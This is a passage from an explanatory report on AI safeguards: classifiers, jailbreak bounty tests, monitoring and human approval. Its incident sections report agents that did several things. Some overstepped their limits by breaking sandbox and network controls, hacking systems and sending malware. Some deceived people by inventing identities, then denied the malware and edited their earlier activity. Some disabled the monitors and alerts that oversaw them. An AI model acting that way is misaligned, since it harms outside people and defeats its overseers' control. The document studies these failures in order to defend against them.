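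The same reasoning applies to a single draft that has probability *p* of being harmful. The operator should block it if *p* × (harm from a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (harm from a false alarm). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block any draft with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. In practice, scores are often poor estimates of probability, and nobody knows exactly how much harm a miss would do. The rule still shows how one filter could serve several tiers, with a lower threshold where the stakes are higher.

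Developers often set a limit on false alarms and then catch as much as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits, one of which allowed at most 0.5 per cent more false alarms on a public collection of longer chats. Their earlier prototype, which had no such limits, was very hard to break but refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website, which hardly any users would have tolerated.

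A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, which moving the threshold can't do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one attempt. Because Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, Anthropic released it with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, including a deliberate "safety margin" of questions that were very probably harmless. In August 2026, after several weeks of rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, Anthropic reported about 85 per cent fewer biology blocks in its tests. It also checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. The announcement gives no miss rate, so an outsider can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

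### What happens after a block

The simplest response to a high score is a stock refusal. Redaction removes only the harmful part of the reply, such as a card number. It works when that part is small and easy to separate, but it's little use for a set of dangerous instructions, because the remaining steps may still be dangerous.

A third option is to have a less capable fallback model answer in place of the first. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when a request to a Fable model is blocked, biology questions go to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback. If a reply is blocked partway through and no fallback is in place, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers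 to discard the partial reply.

A fallback makes false alarms less harmful, since a student with an innocent question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. That justifies a lower threshold for triggering the filter than a flat refusal would. The fallback helps specialists less, and Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research for now. To discourage coordinated attacks on the filters, the company also charges for some requests that it blocks before any reply begins, so a researcher can end up paying for a request blocked by mistake. Anthropic limits these charges to the categories where it finds the fewest false alarms.

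The shop probably has no second model. It could offer to connect the customer with an employee instead, which would be better service as long as false alarms are rare.

### Input filters and trained refusals

An input filter checks what goes into the model. Anthropic's filters on Fable models check search results, files and saved memories as well as the user's message, so a document the user has never read can cause a block.

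A refusal can also come from the model itself, without separate software, because developers train most chat models to decline dangerous requests. Customers may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter refused, but software developers can, because Anthropic attaches a category to each classifier block that shows which filter acted.

Sharma and colleagues measured these layers separately on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break their system. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16 per cent of the prompts. Training it to refuse reduced this only to about 14 per cent. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the filters and so received useless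 answers. The sample is therefore weak evidence about ordinary dangerous requests, which trained refusals may handle much better. But it shows that a model's own refusals can add very little protection against people trying to get around them.

Separate input and output filters can miss a harmful exchange when the question and answer each look harmless alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both filters with an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the question that prompted it.

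### How well Anthropic's classifiers perform

The two generations of Constitutional Classifiers have the most detailed public measurements of any filter discussed here. Both target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results don't show how well filters catch insults or bad advice. Nearly all the authors work for Anthropic, which sells the models the filters protect.

To test the first generation, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. They offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. Nobody got the protected model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this test used the prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic,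 which is too much for deployment, so it doesn't show that a deployable filter would work as well.

The team used automated attacks to test a more practical version of the classifiers. When the model had only its trained refusals, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and the classifiers cut this to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals amounts to about 19 more in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was higher for chemistry questions. Anthropic later reported that a participant in a bug bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

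The second generation checks traffic in two stages. As a model produces each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds the results to get a score, which takes very little extra computation. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

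If the probe's score is high enough, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. The first stage can also raise many false alarms, because users notice nothing unless the second stage flags the request too. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of requests to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. At those rates, 55,000 of the million chats in the example would get a second check and 500 would be blocked. OpenAI's filter for biology also has two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for the topic rather than for attempts to get around the safeguards.

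The team compared four designs. A breach, in this table, is a method that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
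| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest gain. Anthropic estimates that the final system costs roughly 1 per cent as much to run as one of its larger models, which removes most of the financial reason to leave such a filter out.

The evidence on security is weaker. The final design's breach rate is based on one breach in about 198,000 attempts. The oldest design's rate would have produced about four breaches in the same number of attempts, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

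Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But in the team's comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, which suggests that most of the fall came from resetting thresholds and other tuning. The final design refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

Determined people still sometimes get past filters. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic says no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

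Persistent attackers are more likely to succeed because a filter's miss rate applies to each attempt. If a filter missed 5 per cent of harmful requests and attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will usually block a similar one. But attackers learn from failures, and an operator that never looks at blocked requests won't notice that one account has made 300 of them.

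In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found a similar limit in a wider group of controls. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms that work while a model is in use and found commercial versions of fifteen. These are ready only where the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium ability. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A filter on a company's servers can't screen the output of a copy that runs somewhere else.

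### Why a filter might be enough for a chatbot

The argument for giving a simple chatbot only a filter has two premises. The first is that the chatbot can cause harm only through its text, so blocking the text blocks the harm. The second is that a person reads the text before anything happens and can ignore it if it's wrong. If both hold, adding an approver or a team of auditors would be expensive and prevent little additional harm.

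The first premise holds for the shop's chatbot, which has no tools. The second holds only if the reader can recognise a bad answer and wants to avoid the harm. Someone seeking help with a weapon wants the harm, which is why model companies filter that subject heavily. In two well-known legal cases, the readers wanted ordinary help or were in serious distress, and no filter prevented the harm.

### A wrong answer about a fare

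In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought return tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot's reply had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

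In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the company's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

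A filter for harmful content would have passed the Air Canada chatbot's reply, which was polite, relevant and free of anything dangerous. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the filter would have passed the reply either way.

The ruling also weakens the second premise. Moffatt read the reply before acting on it but had no reason to doubt it. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A company that relies on customers to catch its chatbot's mistakes may therefore have to pay for those they miss.

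The shop could instead use a filter that gives a judge model the returns policy along with each draft and asks whether the draft promises anything the policy doesn't. This would catch the forty-day promise if the judge compared the two correctly, but it would add a second model's cost and errors to every reply. The chatbot could also quote the policy, which is cheaper and harder to get wrong. Or the shop could accept an occasional claim of this size and correct the chatbot when a customer complains, as Air Canada said it would. That would be reasonable for a rare mistake, but much less so if the chatbot had made the same promise to a thousand people.

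### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes detailed but unproven claims about the company's filters.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The family says OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, as it did when users asked for copyrighted text, but never did. They also say the last image Adam sent scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk.

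If these figures are right, two different things failed. The classifier missed the case it scored at zero. It detected the 23 messages it scored above 90 per cent, which almost any threshold would have caught, but the family says there was no effective response to those scores.

OpenAI disputes the family's account of the death. In a court filing covered by Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT did not cause the death and directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company also says he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of chats that need more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing"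 and said OpenAI tried to blame everyone else, including Adam.

The 100 referrals and the 377 flags could both be accurate. A referral is a response to a flag, but it leaves the person in danger to take the next step. A block isn't obviously better, since a stock refusal could leave a distressed teenager with nobody to talk to at four in the morning. Alerting another person might have helped most, but an output filter doesn't do that.

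Alerting someone about every flag would be hard at ChatGPT's scale. The service had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and false alarms on 0.1 per cent of them would mean 900,000 alerts a week. But 20 flags in a week from one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag. A filter that scores each message separately and keeps no count can't use that evidence.

OpenAI has since acknowledged some of these weaknesses. In August 2025 it wrote that harmful content usually got through because the classifier had underrated its severity, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds. It also said its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

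Several later changes go beyond filtering single messages. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that notify parents if a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes sending sensitive conversations to safer models, much like a fallback, and reports that updates to the default model reduced inadequate responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The company has also added "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk forward as conversations continue. It reports a 39 per cent improvement in safe responses in tests on suicide and self-harm. All these percentages come from OpenAI's own evaluations and measure what the chatbot writes, which may not correspond closely to what happens to its users.

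In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had combined several mental-health cases over ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. In October eight state attorneys general filed separate suits accusing the company of various illegal practices, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### What a filter cannot see

Moffatt's problem was that the reply left out a fact. A filter can check a fact only if someone gives it a reliable source. This is easy for a returns policy but much harder for an assessment of a foreign port, where the reports may disagree or be wrong.

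A filter that checks only an assistant's prose would miss problems in its actions, such as an extra recipient on a message. If a shop's chatbot could issue refunds, it might write "I've refunded your coat" while its tool call sends £4,000 instead of £40. A filter on the tool call could catch the wrong amount, and some companies now use classifiers to check an agent's actions before it takes them.

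A cleared analyst may need the intelligence office's assistant to summarize a secret report accurately, but it would be a serious breach if the software showed the same summary to a colleague who isn't entitled to it. A filter can't detect that breach from the wording alone. The office could give the filter each reader's clearance, but the filter would also need a list of the reports the summary drew on, and the model may have combined twelve of them in a single paragraph.

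## Monitoring

A filter on the intelligence office's assistant usually has no list of the reports the assistant used for an answer. The software can easily produce one by recording every report the assistant opens. Monitoring starts with these records. A rule or a second model then detects something odd in them, an alert goes out, somebody investigates, and somebody responds.

Suppose one night the assistant opens 600 reports in an hour under the account of an analyst who normally reads about 20 a day. The log records each report opened, and a rule compares the count with the analyst's usual number and alerts the duty officer. She reads the log and finds that the analyst asked one ordinary question about shipping, and that the assistant began opening reports in bulk just after it visited a particular web page. She suspends the session, blocks the page and looks for other sessions that opened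 it. If she had found that the analyst was reassigned that morning and was catching up, she would have closed the alert as a false alarm.

A failure at any step of monitoring can make the other steps useless. If recording, detection, alerting, investigation and response each worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all five would work together only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

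### What to record

A log of prompts and replies covers nearly everything the shop's chatbot does, because it only replies to messages. A comprehensive log for an agent also includes each tool call and its result, the data the agent retrieved, its memory (notes it keeps from one session to the next), changes to its access, and network traffic from the machine it runs on.

Investigators can learn things from these records that they can't learn from the conversation. The tool calls show who actually received a message, whatever the assistant wrote about it. The retrieved data lets an investigator find which of twelve reports contained a hidden instruction. Memory matters because an instruction that gets into an agent's notes on Monday may have no effect until Thursday, in a conversation that looks normal. A company could learn from the access record that an office manager connected the agent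 to her email, and when.

Network traffic logs are the least detailed of these records, since they may contain only addresses, times and amounts of data. But they can capture data leaving by a route nobody thought of as a tool, such as a chat window that loads images from the web.

### Live monitoring and later review

A live monitor checks an action before or during it and can stop it. It has to decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far. If it holds each tool call for two seconds, a task with 300 calls takes ten minutes longer. A person who reviews the records later can see the whole session, compare it with other sessions, and spend an afternoon on it, but can't prevent anything in it. It makes sense to check the few irreversible actions live and leave most of the others for later review. An auditor may sample the same records months afterwards.

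Monitors also look for different kinds of trouble. Misuse is a person's attempt to do harm with the system, and it can often be seen only across many requests or several accounts. A malfunction is an error without ill intent, like the chatbot's forty-day promise, and finding one requires a correct answer to compare with the output. Misbehaviour occurs when the system takes steps its operators didn't authorise, usually to finish a task they gave it. To find it, a monitor has to compare the system's actions with the assigned task.

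The same log entry can have several explanations. If the assistant sends a report to an unknown address, the analyst using it may have asked it to, or the model may have confused two similar names or decided that an outsider could help with the task. The duty officer can halt the session without knowing which explanation is correct, but she needs to know before she suspends the analyst.

### Why systems that act need monitoring

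An output filter checks one exchange at a time, but the harm an agent does may be spread over hundreds of steps that each look acceptable. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations. AI automated roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. A single request to examine a server is weak evidence of an attack, because security staff routinely probe their own networks, but the same requests aimed at thirty unrelated organisations are much harder to explain innocently.

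Access to private data creates a similar problem even if the system can't change anything. It's normal for a customer to ask the shop's chatbot about one order, but probably not about 900. This is the main reason the simple scale adds monitoring as soon as a system can read private data. The Five Eyes security agencies' guidance also recommends monitoring for agents.

Longer tasks also give the system more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. The company found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access. It then improved its safeguards and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that it judged all the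 misses to be low-severity. The replay is useful evidence, but it was a fairly easy test because the company already knew about those failures when it improved the safeguards.

A chatbot without tools can also need this kind of monitoring. In a case like Adam Raine's, a monitor that counted flags per account could raise an alert as the flags became more frequent.

### What practitioners find difficult

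Monitoring AI systems is still a young practice. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the difficulties for NIST in a report numbered AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal staff at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at the largest. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. The result has six categories of monitoring, here with invented examples:

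| Category | Question | What a monitor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The chatbot quotes last year's returns policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Replies take a minute on Saturdays |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Analysts no longer open the reports behind a summary |
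| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A web page sets off hundreds of searches |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | The chatbot no longer tells customers it is an AI system |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Lonely customers talk to the chatbot for hours |

Most generally, participants lacked trusted standards. They often didn't know what to measure, which tools anyone had assessed, or what to do after finding an anomaly. They also lacked baselines (records of normal behaviour against which to judge deviations) and high-quality sets of correct answers. Logs were scattered across many machines. Companies that build models often can't see how customers use them, and customers have no access to the models' inner workings. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, which their employers don't monitor.

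Participants also described shortages of money and qualified staff, and competitive pressure to release products quickly. Rao and colleagues single out one of the security problems, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour.

Relatively few of the difficulties in monitoring concern recording itself. Companies can buy logging tools, and the market for them is growing quickly. It is harder to decide which log entries should alert someone immediately, even at night, and what that person may then switch off.

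The findings are opinions and excerpts, so they can't be used to estimate how often monitoring fails. The team worked from workshop notes and stopped collecting papers in June 2025, before the incidents of 2026. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, lists among its open questions whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk, although most tier schemes assume that it should.

### The AI Security Institute incident

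The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious monitoring failure in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure their full capabilities.

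AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures aren't good estimates of a general rate, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

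In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed the change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then looked up the project's maintainers, invented identities to press them for approval, and sent some of them harmful files. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused to approve the code.

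The software developer Simon Willison (2026), quoting the institute's technical report, reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of this sequence. The passages he quotes also do not make clear how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed code change. Staff stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading.

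| Safeguard | What it did | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' filters | Nothing, because AISI had switched them off | Block requests or actions related to hacking |
| Sandbox (an isolated environment for the agents) | Separated the agents from AISI's other systems | Limit what they did on the open internet |
| General network monitoring | Raised the alert on 28 July | Examine the agents' actions as they happened |
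| AISI's response | Ended all runs within an hour of the alert | Undo what agents had already sent or posted |
| Project maintainer | Refused the malicious code | Protect anyone outside that project |
| Later review | Found the 19 actions | Prevent any of them |

The sandbox's good record is weak evidence of its security, since no agent tried to break out of it. The maintainer wasn't one of AISI's safeguards. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

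The response was fast, taking an hour from the alert, but the first unsanctioned actions had occurred up to three days before the alert. Monitoring the agents' actions in real time might have saved a day or more, while halving the response time would have saved thirty minutes.

AISI draws much the same lesson and is introducing monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task. It will also require a reason for giving agents internet access, limit that access more finely, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit. It will check that each task has a legitimate solution, because faulty instructions led some agents to believe that theirs had none. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the technical report,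 notes as another possible factor that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

Outside experts disagreed about how surprising the incident was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to the human decisions behind it: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the agents' behaviour more seriously because several developers have seen something similar. He considers the experiment reasonable but thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

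Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. That slightly overstates AISI's failure, since its general monitoring did raise the alarm. Willison was most surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. Restrictions may well have been a better remedy than monitoring, because the agents needed the internet mainly to download tools. A list of permitted download sites would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions without monitoring.

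### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

Companies that build advanced models also use them internally for coding and research. Often, a second model reads transcripts of an agent's work and flags anything suspicious for employees to examine. OpenAI has described its monitoring system in some detail, largely because of a failure in July 2026. During an internal hacking test, its models got around the controls on their internet access and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

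Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. The new system first applies classifiers to the model's internal activity at every token, much like the probes in Anthropic's filter. Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated investigators, which examine tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

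The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because, if they had to confirm the breach before pausing, an agent could carry on for as long as the experts disagreed.

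OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic's least compute-intensive filter adds only about 1 per cent, though the two serve different purposes. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the figure covers internal research and that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors.

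By October, OpenAI's design had four automated layers before a person responds: probes, a model that reviews flagged activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The company tests these layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how safeguards change over a model's life. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers it closely in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. In the next stage, employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. The last stage is release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety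 review before each wider stage.

OpenAI removes the strict isolation once employees need the model for their work, and then relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. In the simple scale, by contrast, each tier keeps every safeguard from the tier below. OpenAI monitors all use of its most advanced models in the first two stages, and most use by customers. After release, AI agents and human reviewers also search across accounts for misuse, such as hacking or work on biological weapons.

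OpenAI can also stop research jobs centrally. *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the output stops too. According to 日本時事新聞, the halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program.

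The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, the delay was well beyond the 30 minutes the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added network controls.

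An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds can make about 17 calls in 35 seconds and 4,500 in two and a half hours. A faster off switch is useful, but a quicker decision would have made far more difference in this case.

OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this documentation with the evidence-based safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, and treats that standard as a goal.

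Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor*, reports two incidents at OpenAI in which coding agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. An operator should therefore keep the log, the monitor and the alert settings where the AI system has no permission to change them.

### Too many alerts

Suppose 40 analysts use the intelligence office's assistant and it makes 300 tool calls a day for each of them, or 12,000 in all. A rule that flags 1 per cent of the calls produces 120 alerts a day. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, that is 20 hours of work a day, nearly all of it on false alarms. After a few weeks, the duty officer may well start closing alerts unread.

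The usual remedy is to have a second model sort the alerts first. If it dismisses 95 per cent of them, six are left, which take an hour to review. But a harmful action now reaches the officer only if the rule flags it and the second model keeps the alert. If the rule flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and the second model keeps 90 per cent of those, only 81 per cent reach the officer. Each extra layer saves labour but may cause more harmful actions to be missed, so the office should occasionally have someone read a few of the dismissed alerts.

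It can also combine alerts from the same session, since thirty of them are probably a single event that the officer can deal with all at once. For the shop, reviewing fifty chats a week may still be enough, because a day's delay in finding a wrong answer about coats does little damage.

### Privacy and the log as a target

Monitoring can intrude on privacy, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers. The monitoring that might have helped Adam Raine, a teenager, would have required a program, and at some point a person, to follow his private conversations over months. Many users would hate being monitored this way, though some parents would welcome it.

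Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs without invading users' privacy, and Rao and colleagues found no settled answer. An operator can have software scan everything and let people read only what it flags, or it can keep counts and categories instead of text. Both reduce the intrusion, but with less detail, an investigator will find it harder to tell whether someone asking about poison is writing a novel or planning to poison someone. Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy, because the times and details of activity can still identify someone.

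The log is also worth stealing. The intelligence office keeps its reports in separate collections, each with its own readers, but the log copies every report the assistant opens into one place. Under the high water mark rule, the log needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive report in it. The office also has to decide who is cleared to read the log, which is difficult for classified systems.

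One solution is to record which report the assistant opened, together with a short code computed from its text, and leave the text where it was. The code changes if anyone alters the report, so an investigator with the right clearance can open the original and check that it is the same version. The office can delete full transcripts after a few months and keep the bare record of actions for longer, but deletion can limit later investigations. AISI, for example, is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and it can do that only where it kept adequate records.

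### Harm that is over before anyone looks

Even a halt within 35 seconds is too slow to stop an AI system from sending a secret assessment to a stranger, because a send call takes less than a second. Only a measure that acts before the call goes through, such as a fixed list of recipients or human approval, can prevent this kind of harm.

Monitoring is much better suited to harm that builds up. The attack on the open-source project took well over a day and many separate posts and messages, and a live monitor could have stopped it at any of them. Small refunds that add up to £20,000 also take time to pay out.

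Late detection still has some value when the first harm can't be undone. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. The intelligence office could warn anyone named in the lost assessment and close the route before the assistant sends a second one.

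## Human approval

The officer who approves the intelligence assistant's messages can stop a bad one before it does harm. But she has to notice that something is wrong, and experiments from 2026 suggest that people who approve an agent's actions often miss problems.

### Actions, outputs and systems

Approval covers several decisions that need different knowledge. Permitting an action means agreeing to one tool call, such as sending a file to an address, so the officer mainly needs facts about the file and the recipient. Releasing an output means agreeing that a piece of work is fit for its readers. For the port assessment, someone who knows about ports has to check the text against its sources, which might take an hour. Allowing a system into use means accepting whatever it may do over the following months, based on test results and a description of its safeguards. The shop's manager makes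 this decision when she approves the chatbot before launch, as does the official who authorises a classified system.

An officer who checks the address and permits an AI system to send its assessment of a port has approved the sending, but not the assessment's claims. If the screen has a single button marked "Approve", the log may later seem to show that she checked the claims too. The screen should make clear which of the two she is approving.

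An office might approve a system once or twice a year, but its agents can propose hundreds of actions a day. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on interviews in public bodies, warns that agents produce events too often for a separate governance unit to handle them all, because communication between such units and the operating departments is already very burdensome. It predicts that much of the responsibility will move to the departments that use the agents, with some central oversight remaining. For example, a central unit could approve systems and leave individual actions to the department.

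Approval also differs from watching an agent and stepping in when something looks wrong, because an action that needs approval waits if the person is away, while a watched one goes ahead. People seem to move from approving to watching as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

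Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how often users stopped something dangerous. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person in the loop is no real control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change has happened.

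### From trigger to record

Suppose the assistant proposes to send the port assessment to an address at an allied ministry. A rule such as "hold any message to an address outside the approved list" has to trigger the request for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Five Eyes agencies in May 2026, says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. An agent that has picked up a hidden instruction can't be relied on to judge whether its next step needs checking.

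The software that executes an agent's tool calls has to hold them until a person approves them, whatever the model produces. Telling the agent to ask first isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

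The approval request should go to someone who understands the material and has no stake in the message going out. In everyday use this is rarely possible, because the person who set the task is usually also the approver. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how such a user has to pursue her own goal while assessing each step of the agent's work as an expert would.

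The officer then needs to see the exact recipient and attachment, the analyst's original request, and where the contents came from. Her approval should cover only what she saw, so if the assistant changes the attachment afterwards, the software should ask her again.

If the reviewer refuses an action, the assistant should receive the refusal and, ideally, the reason. It may then try another way to get the same result, so repeated refusals need a limit. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code asks a person to step in after its automatic checker refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if nobody is there to ask.

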